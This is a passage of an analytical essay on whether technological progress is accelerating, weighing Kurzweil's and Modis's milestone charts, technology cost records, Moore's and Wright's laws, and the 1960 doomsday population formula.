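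Curves with more adjustable numbers will fit the past better even when they predict worse. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) therefore compares four curves on six measures of computing, storage and communications using a score that penalises each extra number. It also allows errors close together in time to resemble each other. A constant growth rate fails in all six cases, but the scores don't settle which accelerating curve is best. One candidate is two exponentials joined at a date the computer picks, so a single past jump in the growth rate could be enough to explain the figures. Nagy and colleagues warn that, even with the penalty, fits to past data are unreliable for prediction.

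An S-curve is especially hard to detect early, when it has barely slowed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had only 12 frontier models to study, and says that without some evidence of slowing, it is essentially impossible to predict when or whether its exponential trend will level off. It is also common to mistake an exponential for an S-curve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* argues that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, as with equipment for printing chips, whose apparent levelling off did not last. A test should therefore follow a function, such as storing data, through successive generations of products.

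The analyst fits each curve to the record up to some past date and uses it to forecast the held-back data after that date. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) scores such forecasts as 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the error from assuming that the old trend continues. If the old trend misses by 4 percentage points and an accelerating curve misses by 2, the curve scores 0.5. If the curve misses by 6, it scores −0.5, which means it forecast less accurately than the old trend.

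Farmer and Lafond used six years of data at a time to make 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. They assumed that each technology would keep improving at a constant rate. If improvement were generally speeding up, such forecasts would mostly be too pessimistic. Forecasts for more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

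These forecasts overlap, so thousands of them provide much less evidence than thousands of independent forecasts would. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond generated artificial records from their constant-rate model, ran the same procedure on them, and measured how large the errors became by chance. Anyone testing for acceleration can do the same and count how often the test finds acceleration in artificial records that have none.

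Two methods can also agree because they share a mistake. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product firms have made. In the vast majority of cases the two methods err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement gives little extra reason to trust either forecast.

### Counting technologies that sped up

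Pooling technologies helps with short, noisy records. Suppose that 15 out of 20 technologies grew faster in the later half of their record. If each was equally likely to speed up or slow down, and they were independent, the chance of 15 or more speeding up is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰ = 21,700/1,048,576, or about 2%.

Finding that 15 of 20 technologies sped up is weaker evidence of broad acceleration if the technologies don't change independently. Suppose the 20 belong to five families whose members speed up or slow down together, and the 15 make up four of those families. If each family is equally likely to speed up or slow down, the chance that at least four will speed up is (5 + 1)/32, or about 19%, so the result is almost no evidence of broad acceleration. All five families would have to speed up for the chance to fall below 5%.

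Real collections are often this lopsided. Of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's main sample, 39 are chemicals, and much of that data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The prices of many chemicals depend on the price of oil, so the 39 are far from independent. Even if the correlation between every pair of 20 technologies is only 0.16, their average is no more precise than an average of five independent ones.

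Rapid progress in one field can also speed up progress in others. If chips make up 10% of a machine's cost and their price falls by 40% a year, the machine gets 4% cheaper in the first year even if nothing else improves. In the second year it gets only 2.5% cheaper, because chips are now a smaller part of the cost. Progress in many products could speed up together for this reason, and then slow down together. The analyst should repeat the test without computing, and then without the products that rely on it most.

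### What would count as evidence

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they have to be set before anyone sees the results. The table assumes that there are ten reasonably independent families of technology, and that a rise of a quarter in the growth rate, such as from 4% a year to 5%, is large enough to matter. The range is the 95% uncertainty range for the median family's change.

| Verdict | Growth rates | Check on the result |
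|---|---|---|
| Broad acceleration | At least nine families sped up; the median rate rose by a quarter or more, and the range excludes zero | It survives without computing, and accelerating curves predict held-back data better in most families |
| Acceleration in one field only | One family sped up by more than chance would explain; for the rest, the range excludes a rise of a quarter | Accelerating curves predict better in that family only |
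| No acceleration | No family sped up by more than chance would explain; the range excludes a rise of a quarter | Accelerating curves predict no better than steady ones |
| Undecided | Anything else | More data or better measures needed |

If no family is really accelerating, nine or more out of ten will still appear to speed up about 1% of the time. Eight or more will do so 5.5% of the time, so the table requires nine. For the claim about one field, each family has to pass at the stricter 0.5% level, because ten separate tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

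The test is likely to leave the question undecided. If each family improves by about 10% a year and has a record as long and noisy as the one for solar panels, it would take about 31 independent families to measure the average change to within a quarter of that rate. Technologies that improve at this speed are usually less noisy than solar panels, and about 13 families would be enough with the noise that Farmer and Lafond find typical.

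## Timelines of major inventions and turning points

Lists of inventions and turning points go back much further than records of cost or performance, some as far as the Big Bang. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used them to argue that change was speeding up long before computers existed, and that a Singularity would follow in the first half of the twenty-first century.

### The law of accelerating returns

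Kurzweil named his argument the "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* he summed it up by saying that as order increases, "the time between salient events grows shorter". Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave a longer version with four main claims:

1. Evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially.
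2. Technology continues biological evolution and follows the same law. People use their best tools to make better ones.
3. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, improves along an S-curve until it reaches its limits. A new method then takes over, and the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential.
4. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the exponential growth rate itself rises.

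In a small model of computing in the same essay, the growth rate rises only because spending on computing rises. Kurzweil assumes that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, W, and that W increases at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives dW/dt = cW, the earlier equation for knowledge with φ at exactly 1, so growth is exponential. He then adds spending on computing, N, which he assumes grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = cNW, and the growth rate rises along with N. But spending on computing can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever. The model also assumes that design never gets harder, whereas Hanson's main objection to runaway growth in 1998 was that it does.

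The third claim holds only if a new method arrives each time an old one reaches its limit, and sometimes none does. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, gives travel speed as an example. For thousands of years nobody could go faster than a horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Trains, cars, aircraft and rockets then raised the record to 24,816 miles per hour in 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon. That record still stood when the chapter came out.

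### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most famous figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. It assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The same method reproduces his claim that the first 25 years would bring a century of progress (20 + 40 + 40). If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the total for the century is about 14,800 years. The doubling time affects the total far more. If the rate doubles every 20 years, the total is about 900 years of progress, and if it doubles every 35 years, about 315.

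Kurzweil says that the time between "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, halves every decade. But he also says that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and takes only a few years now. Going from 150 years to 3 takes fewer than six halvings, or an average of one every 177 years over that millennium. He accounts for this by saying that the acceleration has itself accelerated. The ten-year figure can therefore describe only recent decades, and the forecast depends on the time continuing to halve every decade for another hundred years.

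It is also unclear what a "year of progress" means. If it is a fixed amount of something, steady growth of 7.2% a year is enough to produce Kurzweil's figure.

### How the charts work

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plots how long ago each milestone happened against how many years passed before the next one, using logarithmic scales for both. The points fall close to a straight line that runs from the early history of life down towards the present. He found the same pattern in lists from fifteen different sources.

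On a line with this slope, the gap to the next event is always about the same share of the time left until the present, so the gaps are half as long halfway to the present. The frequency of events therefore follows a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on the date the chart-maker calls "now". Kurzweil's law describes exponential growth, or exponential growth whose rate also rises exponentially, and neither reaches infinity at any date. So even if the chart is accurate, it does not show the growth the law predicts.

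### Modis's S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, used similar data to predict a slowdown. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists with 302 dates into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. His sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan, *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and he wrote the thirteenth list himself.

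Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. Because this calculation uses only the gaps, a milestone followed by a 10-year gap counts as adding ten times as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap, whatever the two events were.

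He fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's place in the sequence rather than its date. In the one he called exponential, each gap is the previous gap divided by 2.13. The next gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3 years and so on, and the infinite series of future gaps would add up to about 25 years. In calendar time, this is hyperbolic growth, like the growth with shrinking doubling times described earlier. In the other, an S-curve, change was fastest around 1990 and the next gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years.

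Modis preferred the S-curve, partly because it fitted better, with a "confidence level" of 70% against 30% for the other curve. Each figure is the chance of seeing misses at least as large as the actual ones if that curve were correct, so neither curve fails the test. The comparison also depends on the margins of error, which Modis set arbitrarily for the last 100 years because he had only one entry for each milestone. Those years matter most because the S-curve bends there. His last three milestones were about 100, 50 and 5 years old, so the gaps between them were 50 and 45 years. If gaps had kept shrinking by a factor of 2.13, the second gap would have been about 23 years.

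Twenty years later, Modis pointed out that none of the milestones the exponential curve had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The S-curve had predicted a milestone around 2033. But *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts artificial intelligence as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years ahead of that forecast. Modis fits a new S-curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and expects the next milestone around 2050, followed by a slowdown.

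The new list shows no slowdown so far. Its last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap in the list is longer than the one before it. Modis reports that the curve accounts for 98% of the variation, but nine of the thirteen values are less than a tenth of the largest. The 98% therefore mostly reflects how well a curve with three adjustable numbers fits the four largest values. Adding one milestone, the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, would make the last three gaps 22, 24 and 28 years, and change would already seem to be slowing.

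Modis also expects a slowdown for a more general reason, arguing that societies rein in runaway trends, as they did with deaths from car accidents and the spread of AIDS. But nearly everyone wanted to reduce those harms, and people have much less reason to hold back a profitable technology.

### The same line from a steady pace

A milestone chart can show strong acceleration where there is none. Imagine a society that has made exactly one notable invention a year for 100,000 years, all equally important. A historian there draws up a short timeline with two events for every tenfold span of time:

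| Years ago | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 70% |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 10 | (none yet) | |

The gaps between inventions shrink from 70,000 years to 20 because the historian chose one invention out of 70,000 from the distant past and one out of 20 from recent decades. The pace of invention never changed, yet the gaps form an almost perfectly straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

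*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post about the Kurzweil and Modis data, gives the general proof. If each event is r times closer to the present than the one before, an event t years ago is followed by a gap of t(1 − 1/r) years. The gap is proportional to t, so the line is straight for any r.

The straight line appears because the historian picked more events per century from recent times. The axes alone do not produce it. A gap can never be longer than the time left until the present, so the most recent gaps must be short, but nine events spaced evenly through the 100,000 years would be about 11,000 years apart, and the chart would be flat. If inventions really had become more frequent in this way, the line would look the same, so the chart can't be used to separate real acceleration from the historian's choice of events.

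Modis's milestones come close to the historian's pattern partly because of how he made them. He sorted his 302 dates into time intervals that get longer on a logarithmic scale as they go back, and chose the intervals so that each would hold one cluster of events. If 28 milestones are evenly spaced on such a scale from 15 billion years ago to 5 years ago, each gap is 2.24 times shorter than the last, which is close to his fitted value of 2.13. Using about that many milestones to cover the same span will give a similar average ratio, regardless of what happened in between.

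There are good reasons to think that people remember recent history in more detail than the distant past. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, noticed that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to halve successively, reaching zero around 2040. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he also asked whether this pattern was only "a by-product of the way humans allocate memory space to past events". A follow-up, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), suggests that people and history books may give equal space to stretches of the past that grow exponentially longer the further back they lie. It also allows each date an error of about 10% either way. For an event 1,280 years before 2040, that leaves a window of some 250 years, in which it would be hard not to find something important.

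*Machines of Loving Grace* compares Kurzweil's view of history to the view from a skyscraper, where nearby things look large and only a few landmarks stand out in the distance. The chapter lists milestones he left out, including gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table and the railway. It also points out that most of his biological milestones lead towards humans, although evolution was producing new kinds of life on many other branches.

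### Always near

In 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart through the 30 or so years between its last event and 2005, and found that the Singularity should already be happening. The technology writer Kevin Kelly generalized this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his blog The Technium. He argued that any chart of this type places the Singularity at the time the chart is drawn, and that Benjamin Franklin could have made one in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was due that year.

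Modis's 2026 list supports Kelly's argument for all but the latest events. The first eight gaps between events, from fire to the Renaissance, each take up 44% to 75% of the time remaining until 2000, and 47% to 76% of the time remaining until 1800. Franklin would have drawn nearly the same line from these events, and could have completed it with inventions that seemed important in his day. Only events from the past few centuries can show whether the line leads to 1800, 2000 or 2040, and critics dispute the choice of those events most.

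In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", arguing that nobody can extend a straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale. He wrote that the charts' only purpose was to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said it can still reach a level at which it transforms the world. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared, but growth from 10 million to 20 million affected everyone.

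Kurzweil is right about both the extension and the internet. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero years ago, so the chart can't show the present or the future. The charts therefore can't support any date for the Singularity. They can support only the claim that the gaps have shrunk, and the historian's list shows that gaps can shrink without any change in the pace of invention.

### Do independent lists solve the problem?

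Kurzweil's best defence is that fifteen sources show the same trend, which makes it unlikely that he picked events to suit his theory. However, this does not remove the recency bias, because all of the compilers were looking back from about the same time. If they all gave recent centuries more space, averaging their lists would reduce individual quirks but not the shared bias.

The lists are also not fully independent. Kurzweil's collection overlaps heavily with Modis's, and both include the lists from Sagan, Boyer, the museum and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Modis supplied the precise dates for several of the lists and acknowledged that the others had influenced his own. Even so, the dates can differ greatly. Modern humans appear 100,000 years ago in the *Britannica* list and 15,000 years ago in the museum's, a difference that looks small on an axis covering ten billion years.

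Many of the lists contain little about technology. Of the first six in Modis's appendix, three include no human inventions. Such lists could agree perfectly about fish, forests and dinosaurs and still provide no evidence about whether technology has accelerated.

Sagan's list, which has the most inventions of the six, compresses the history of the universe into a one-year calendar in which each second represents about 475 years. Its last eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Egypt to the twentieth century, are about 480 years apart on average and show no acceleration. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling in the calendar one second at a time. The calendar format produced this steady pace, just as the historian's logarithmic timeline produced an accelerating one.

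People surely invent more per century now than they did in the Stone Age, but this might be only because there are more people. An earlier post on the blog that published the proof attributed the acceleration of the last two thousand years to population growth, with about two breakthroughs per century for every billion people. At that rate, invention would speed up while the population grew and stop speeding up when it levelled off. Lists of milestones are too sparse and selective to test this explanation against Kurzweil's.

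In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his law of accelerating returns and his date of 2045 for the Singularity. He now describes the law mainly as a feedback loop in information technologies such as computing, where each advance makes the next one easier to design. This narrower version is easier to check because people can measure the price and speed of computers without deciding which events were important.

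## Performance and cost records of individual technologies

Records of cost and performance exist for many technologies besides computers. They are the most direct evidence on whether many fields sped up together.

### Computing before 2000

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about once a year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, or growth of 41% a year, the version people now call Moore's law. Smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power, so people began to use the name for the speed and price of computers too.

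Engineers named other trends in the same way. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) lists "laws" under which the storage density of magnetic disks doubles every year and home network speeds grow by 50% a year. It also lists laws under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years and commercial software slows by half every 18 months. The software slowdown would cancel the benefit of faster chips.

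Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. To include earlier machines, Moravec, Kurzweil and Nordhaus each estimated how much calculation a given sum of money could buy with any kind of machine. The table shows how long the amount of calculation took to double.

| Series | Before electronic computers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 4 years (1900–1940) | 2 years (1940–1980), then less |
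| Kurzweil | 3 years (1910–1950) | 2 years (1950–1966), 1 year by 2001 |
| Nordhaus | about 30 years (the century before the Second World War) | 1.6 years on average (1940–2001) |

All three series show the growth rate rising during the twentieth century, so computing did accelerate in the strong sense. They disagree most about the early years. Moravec estimated a thousandfold improvement between 1900 and 1940, whereas Nordhaus, in *The Progress of Computing* (2001), found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the whole century before the Second World War. In the final version of that study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he estimated that computing had improved since manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard, and found a major break in the trend around the war.

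The rate seems to have risen again later. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* interprets Nordhaus's figures for the 1980s and 1990s as a tenfold gain every four years, or 78% a year. Since his average for 1940 to 2001 is 55%, the rate for 1940 to 1980 would be about 45% a year, close to Moravec's 41%. Two rises in a century could be the start of runaway acceleration or two separate jumps, the first of which came when electronics replaced gears and relays.

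### Chips since 2005

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, was the first measure to stop following Moore's law. Intel's processors went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, a pace of one doubling every 28 years. Engineers could still shrink transistors, but they could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep faster chips from overheating. Instead, they put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can be split into parts.

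The number of transistors kept rising for much longer. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971. Rubin, a processor that Nvidia announced for 2026, has 168 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. The number per piece therefore doubled 26 times in 55 years, or once every 2.1 years. However, each piece is more than 60 times the size of the 1971 chip, and the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. The pace has also slowed recently. Nvidia's largest chip of 2022 had 80 billion transistors on a similar area, so the latest doubling took nearly four years.

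Cost matters more to users than either of these measures. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which accounts for new types of chip and for cloud computing (renting time on someone else's machines), found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly. The decline began to slow only in the mid-2010s, so dating the slowdown from clock speeds alone would put it about ten years too early.

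Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to technical progress. Memory chips more than doubled in price between mid-2025 and early 2026 because companies building AI data centres were buying so many of them.

Kurzweil's law requires the growth rate to keep rising. The rate in computing rose for most of a century and then fell, though computing still improves faster than most technologies.

### How fast other technologies improve

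Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, began measuring other technologies in 2003 to see how they compared with Moore's law, according to the World Economic Forum (2015). In 2006 he and Heebyung Koh published records for storing information, moving it and transforming it by calculation. They tracked each task rather than each device, so they could include punched cards and magnetic disks in one series. Magee and several colleagues extended the work to 28 technologies in 2016 and again found roughly steady exponential improvement, though the rates varied widely. Performance grew exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not.

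Farmer and Lafond's collection shows how widely the rates differ. The table converts some of their averages into yearly changes in cost, after inflation.

| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 18 months |
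| Laser diodes | 13 | −30% | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −11% | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | −8% | 9 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −4% | 17 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | no clear trend |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | 20 | +14% | cost rose |

The gap in the middle of the table appears across all 53 technologies whose costs fell significantly. The first five in the table got cheaper by 30% or more a year, and none of the other 48 by more than about 11%. Four of the five are electronic hardware. Farmer and Lafond also report that coal, after inflation, cost about the same in their latest figures as it did more than a century earlier, in 1890.

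Measured records like these exist for only a small part of technology. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee tried to cover nearly all of it in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, published in final form in 2021. They sorted about five million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 fields and estimated each field's rate of improvement in three steps:

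1. They calculated how central each patent is in the network of patents that cite one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A central patent lies on many of the paths that link earlier inventions to later ones.
2. They took 30 technologies with measured rates and fitted a formula linking the rate to the average centrality of the technology's patents. In their formula, each extra 0.1 of centrality multiplies the rate by about 1.9.
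3. They applied the formula to the other fields.

The preprint's estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management software. The average is 19%, but more than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5% a year and nearly 83% by less than 25%. Only 201 fields, or 11%, improve faster than computer chips, which are estimated at 36.5%. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which reports the published version, gives a range of 2% to 216% and a rate of 42% for chips, with over 80% of fields below 25%.

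The highest estimates are the least reliable. The 20 fastest-improving fields all involve software, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods. But the estimates show the same general pattern as Farmer and Lafond's cost data, in which most technologies improve slowly and a few, mainly in computing and communications, improve very fast.

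Software for controlling car engines improves by 176% a year, which places it among the 20 fastest-improving fields, while the largest field for the engines themselves improves by 14% a year. Adding computing to an older machine can make one part improve as fast as computing does without making the rest improve any faster.

### How many of the rates are rising

None of this shows that the rates themselves are rising, and only one of these studies tested for that directly. Nagy and colleagues (2011) rejected a constant rate for all six of their information technology series, though a single jump could explain the result. The series came from Koh and Magee, and five of them go back to the nineteenth century. They belong to one family, so they aren't six independent cases, and they can't count as separate confirmation because they overlap with the computing records above.

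Outside information technology, the studies provide no comparable count, and most of their series are too short for one. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, examined 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. They found a strong tendency towards constant rates, with long-run information technology as the exception. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in the trends of their 66 technologies, but thought them too small and too rare to spoil forecasts that assumed a constant rate. The patent estimates can't show whether a field's rate changed, because the method assigns each field a single rate for the whole period.

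All six information technology series show a rising rate of improvement, and no such result exists for any other field. By the standards proposed earlier for a fair test, this is good evidence of acceleration in information technology but leaves the question open for other fields.

Energy costs may have fallen faster than past trends implied. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* describes a comparison of forecasts with actual costs in 2019 for six energy technologies. For five of the six, the actual cost was lower than both the middle forecast based on past trends and the middle forecast based on expert opinion. If each technology independently had an even chance of falling below the middle forecast, at least five would fall below it 11% of the time. Energy technologies share suppliers, subsidies and materials, so the real chance is higher.

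### Time or production

Nagy and colleagues mainly wanted to know what drives the trends. They compared several formulas, two of which matter here:

- Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time: cost = B·e^(−mt).
- Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on x, the total number of units that firms have ever made: cost = B·x^(−w).

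B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts of the held-back data, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The two usually agree because production also tends to grow exponentially. If x grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = wg.

Wright's law and Moore's law have different implications for acceleration. Suppose that cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles. If production doubles every three years, cost falls by 7% a year. If demand takes off and production starts to double every 18 months, cost will fall by 14% a year under Wright's law but continue to fall by 7% under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, the costs of different technologies could therefore all fall faster during a general boom, but each decline would slow again once that technology's market stopped growing so fast.

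The Second World War offers a partial test of these laws, because governments suddenly ordered huge quantities of equipment for reasons unrelated to its cost. A 2020 study by Lafond and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues summarise, found that growing production and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of military products. If that is typical, a law that predicts cost from production alone or from time alone is incomplete.

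### Fast, slow and reversed

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007, halving about every 19 months. New machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once then cut it to under $8,000 by late 2011, halving it every five months. By 2022 it was about $525, and each halving since 2011 had taken nearly three years. By 2025 one manufacturer was advertising genomes for less than $100, though that price excludes some of the costs in the earlier figures.

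The sharp acceleration visible in sequencing by 2011 came from one change of method. *The real cost of sequencing* explains Moore's law as a series of S-curves from different innovations, much as Kurzweil explained long exponentials. Whether such a series speeds up or slows down depends on how often new methods arrive and how much each one adds.

Solar panels have improved much more evenly. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical cost in 2023 at about $0.26 in 2020 dollars. These sources' figures imply that the price fell by roughly 17% a year up to 1980, 10% a year from then until 2013, and 12% a year over the next decade. The rate of decline shows no lasting rise over the whole period.

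The cost of wind power is falling more slowly than it used to. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the cost of turbines has fallen by 4% a year, but that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. If the turbine is half the total cost at first, the total falls by 2% in the first year. After fifty years the turbine is an eighth of the total, which then falls by 0.5% a year. They expect the cost of wind power to approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour.

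They forecast that solar power will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling exponentially. But if solar and wind installations kept growing at recent rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Using Wright's law with more plausible growth, they expect solar power to cost $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

Batteries have improved faster than *The Second Machine Age* suggested. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the book said that batteries hadn't improved exponentially because they are chemical rather than digital devices. But the price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $110 in 2025, or by roughly 15% a year. The patent method gives a rate of 13% a year for its main battery field. These rates are fast for a physical product, though far slower than those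 of computing in its best decades.

Airliners have not become faster since the 1950s. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at close to 600 miles per hour, and most of today's jets fly slightly slower to save fuel. Concorde flew at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but no supersonic airliner has carried paying passengers since. Airliners did improve in other ways, including safety and fuel use. Speeds stopped rising because flying faster than sound is noisy and expensive, and few passengers would pay for it.

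Nuclear power in the United States became more expensive, with a general rise that Farmer and Lafond describe as twofold or threefold. Their average increase of 14% a year overstates the trend because it depends only on the first and last of 20 erratic values. Recent projects have not reversed the upward trend. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Britain's Hinkley Point C, once due to open in 2023, was still under construction in 2026.

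### Chislenko's objection

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Chislenko argued that people always pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, because its growth is the most exciting trend at the time. They first watched population, which for a time grew along a hyperbolic curve. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy use, and when that slowed they turned to space travel. By 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for that quantity's explosive growth, and people forgot their recent excitement about another. Chislenko recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

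The objection makes a claim about selection and a prediction, and the cross-technology samples clearly support the claim about selection. Someone who judges technology by chips is judging it by a field that improves faster than almost nine tenths of the others. Farmer and Lafond also find that the fastest-improving technologies have the most erratic rates. If a technology's cost falls by 10% a year, that rate typically varies by about 10 percentage points from year to year, and if the cost falls by 40%, the rate varies by about 40 points. The most exciting trend at any moment therefore probably owes part of its speed to luck.

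Chislenko's prediction that computing would soon peak was less accurate. Clock speeds stalled about six years after he wrote. Growth in disk capacity slowed next. The largest hard disks held 3 terabytes in 2010 and 36 terabytes in 2025, a doubling about every four years instead of every year. But the cost of computation kept falling at its old pace until the mid-2010s, more than 15 years after his prediction, and transistor counts are still rising.

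Vinge agreed that attention works this way, and added that engineers do something similar when they use the big gains in computer chips to make up for poor progress elsewhere, such as in battery life. But he thought the plausible link between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence was an "external, objective excuse" for treating hardware trends as special. If superhuman intelligence never came, he wrote, people would get enthusiastic about other things, and progress would continue along narrower paths.

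Anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that many fields are speeding up together. If computing matters because it might produce intelligence, the rate at which airliners or chemicals improve is irrelevant to Vinge's argument, and the slow technologies in these samples are not evidence against it. The fast ones support his argument only if they help to build intelligent machines. The samples can't show whether more computing power leads to more intelligence.

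For Vinge's argument, the amount of computing developers devote to AI matters as well as its price. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that the computing power used to train the most advanced AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade. That is 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase, of which Moore's law would account for five doublings. Much of the rest came from buying more chips and running them for longer, so the computing that bears most directly on intelligence grew very fast even though its cost was falling more slowly than before.

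## World population and output over the very long run

Unlike invention timelines, figures for population and output don't depend on anyone's choice of important events. But few societies counted their people before modern times, and none measured output.

### The doomsday formula

In November 1960 three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in which world population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In most species, they reasoned, a larger population means more competition for food and slower growth, which produces an S-curve. People can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and obtained

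N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1% a year in 1928 and 2% in 1977. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. This is hyperbolic growth with φ at about 2. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke.

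| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| October 2026 | 1,700 billion | 8.3 billion |

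The estimates up to 1990 are those used in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones come from the United Nations.

The formula predicted world population well for more than 30 years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above its prediction in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that plots the formula against the data, dates their divergence to about 2000.

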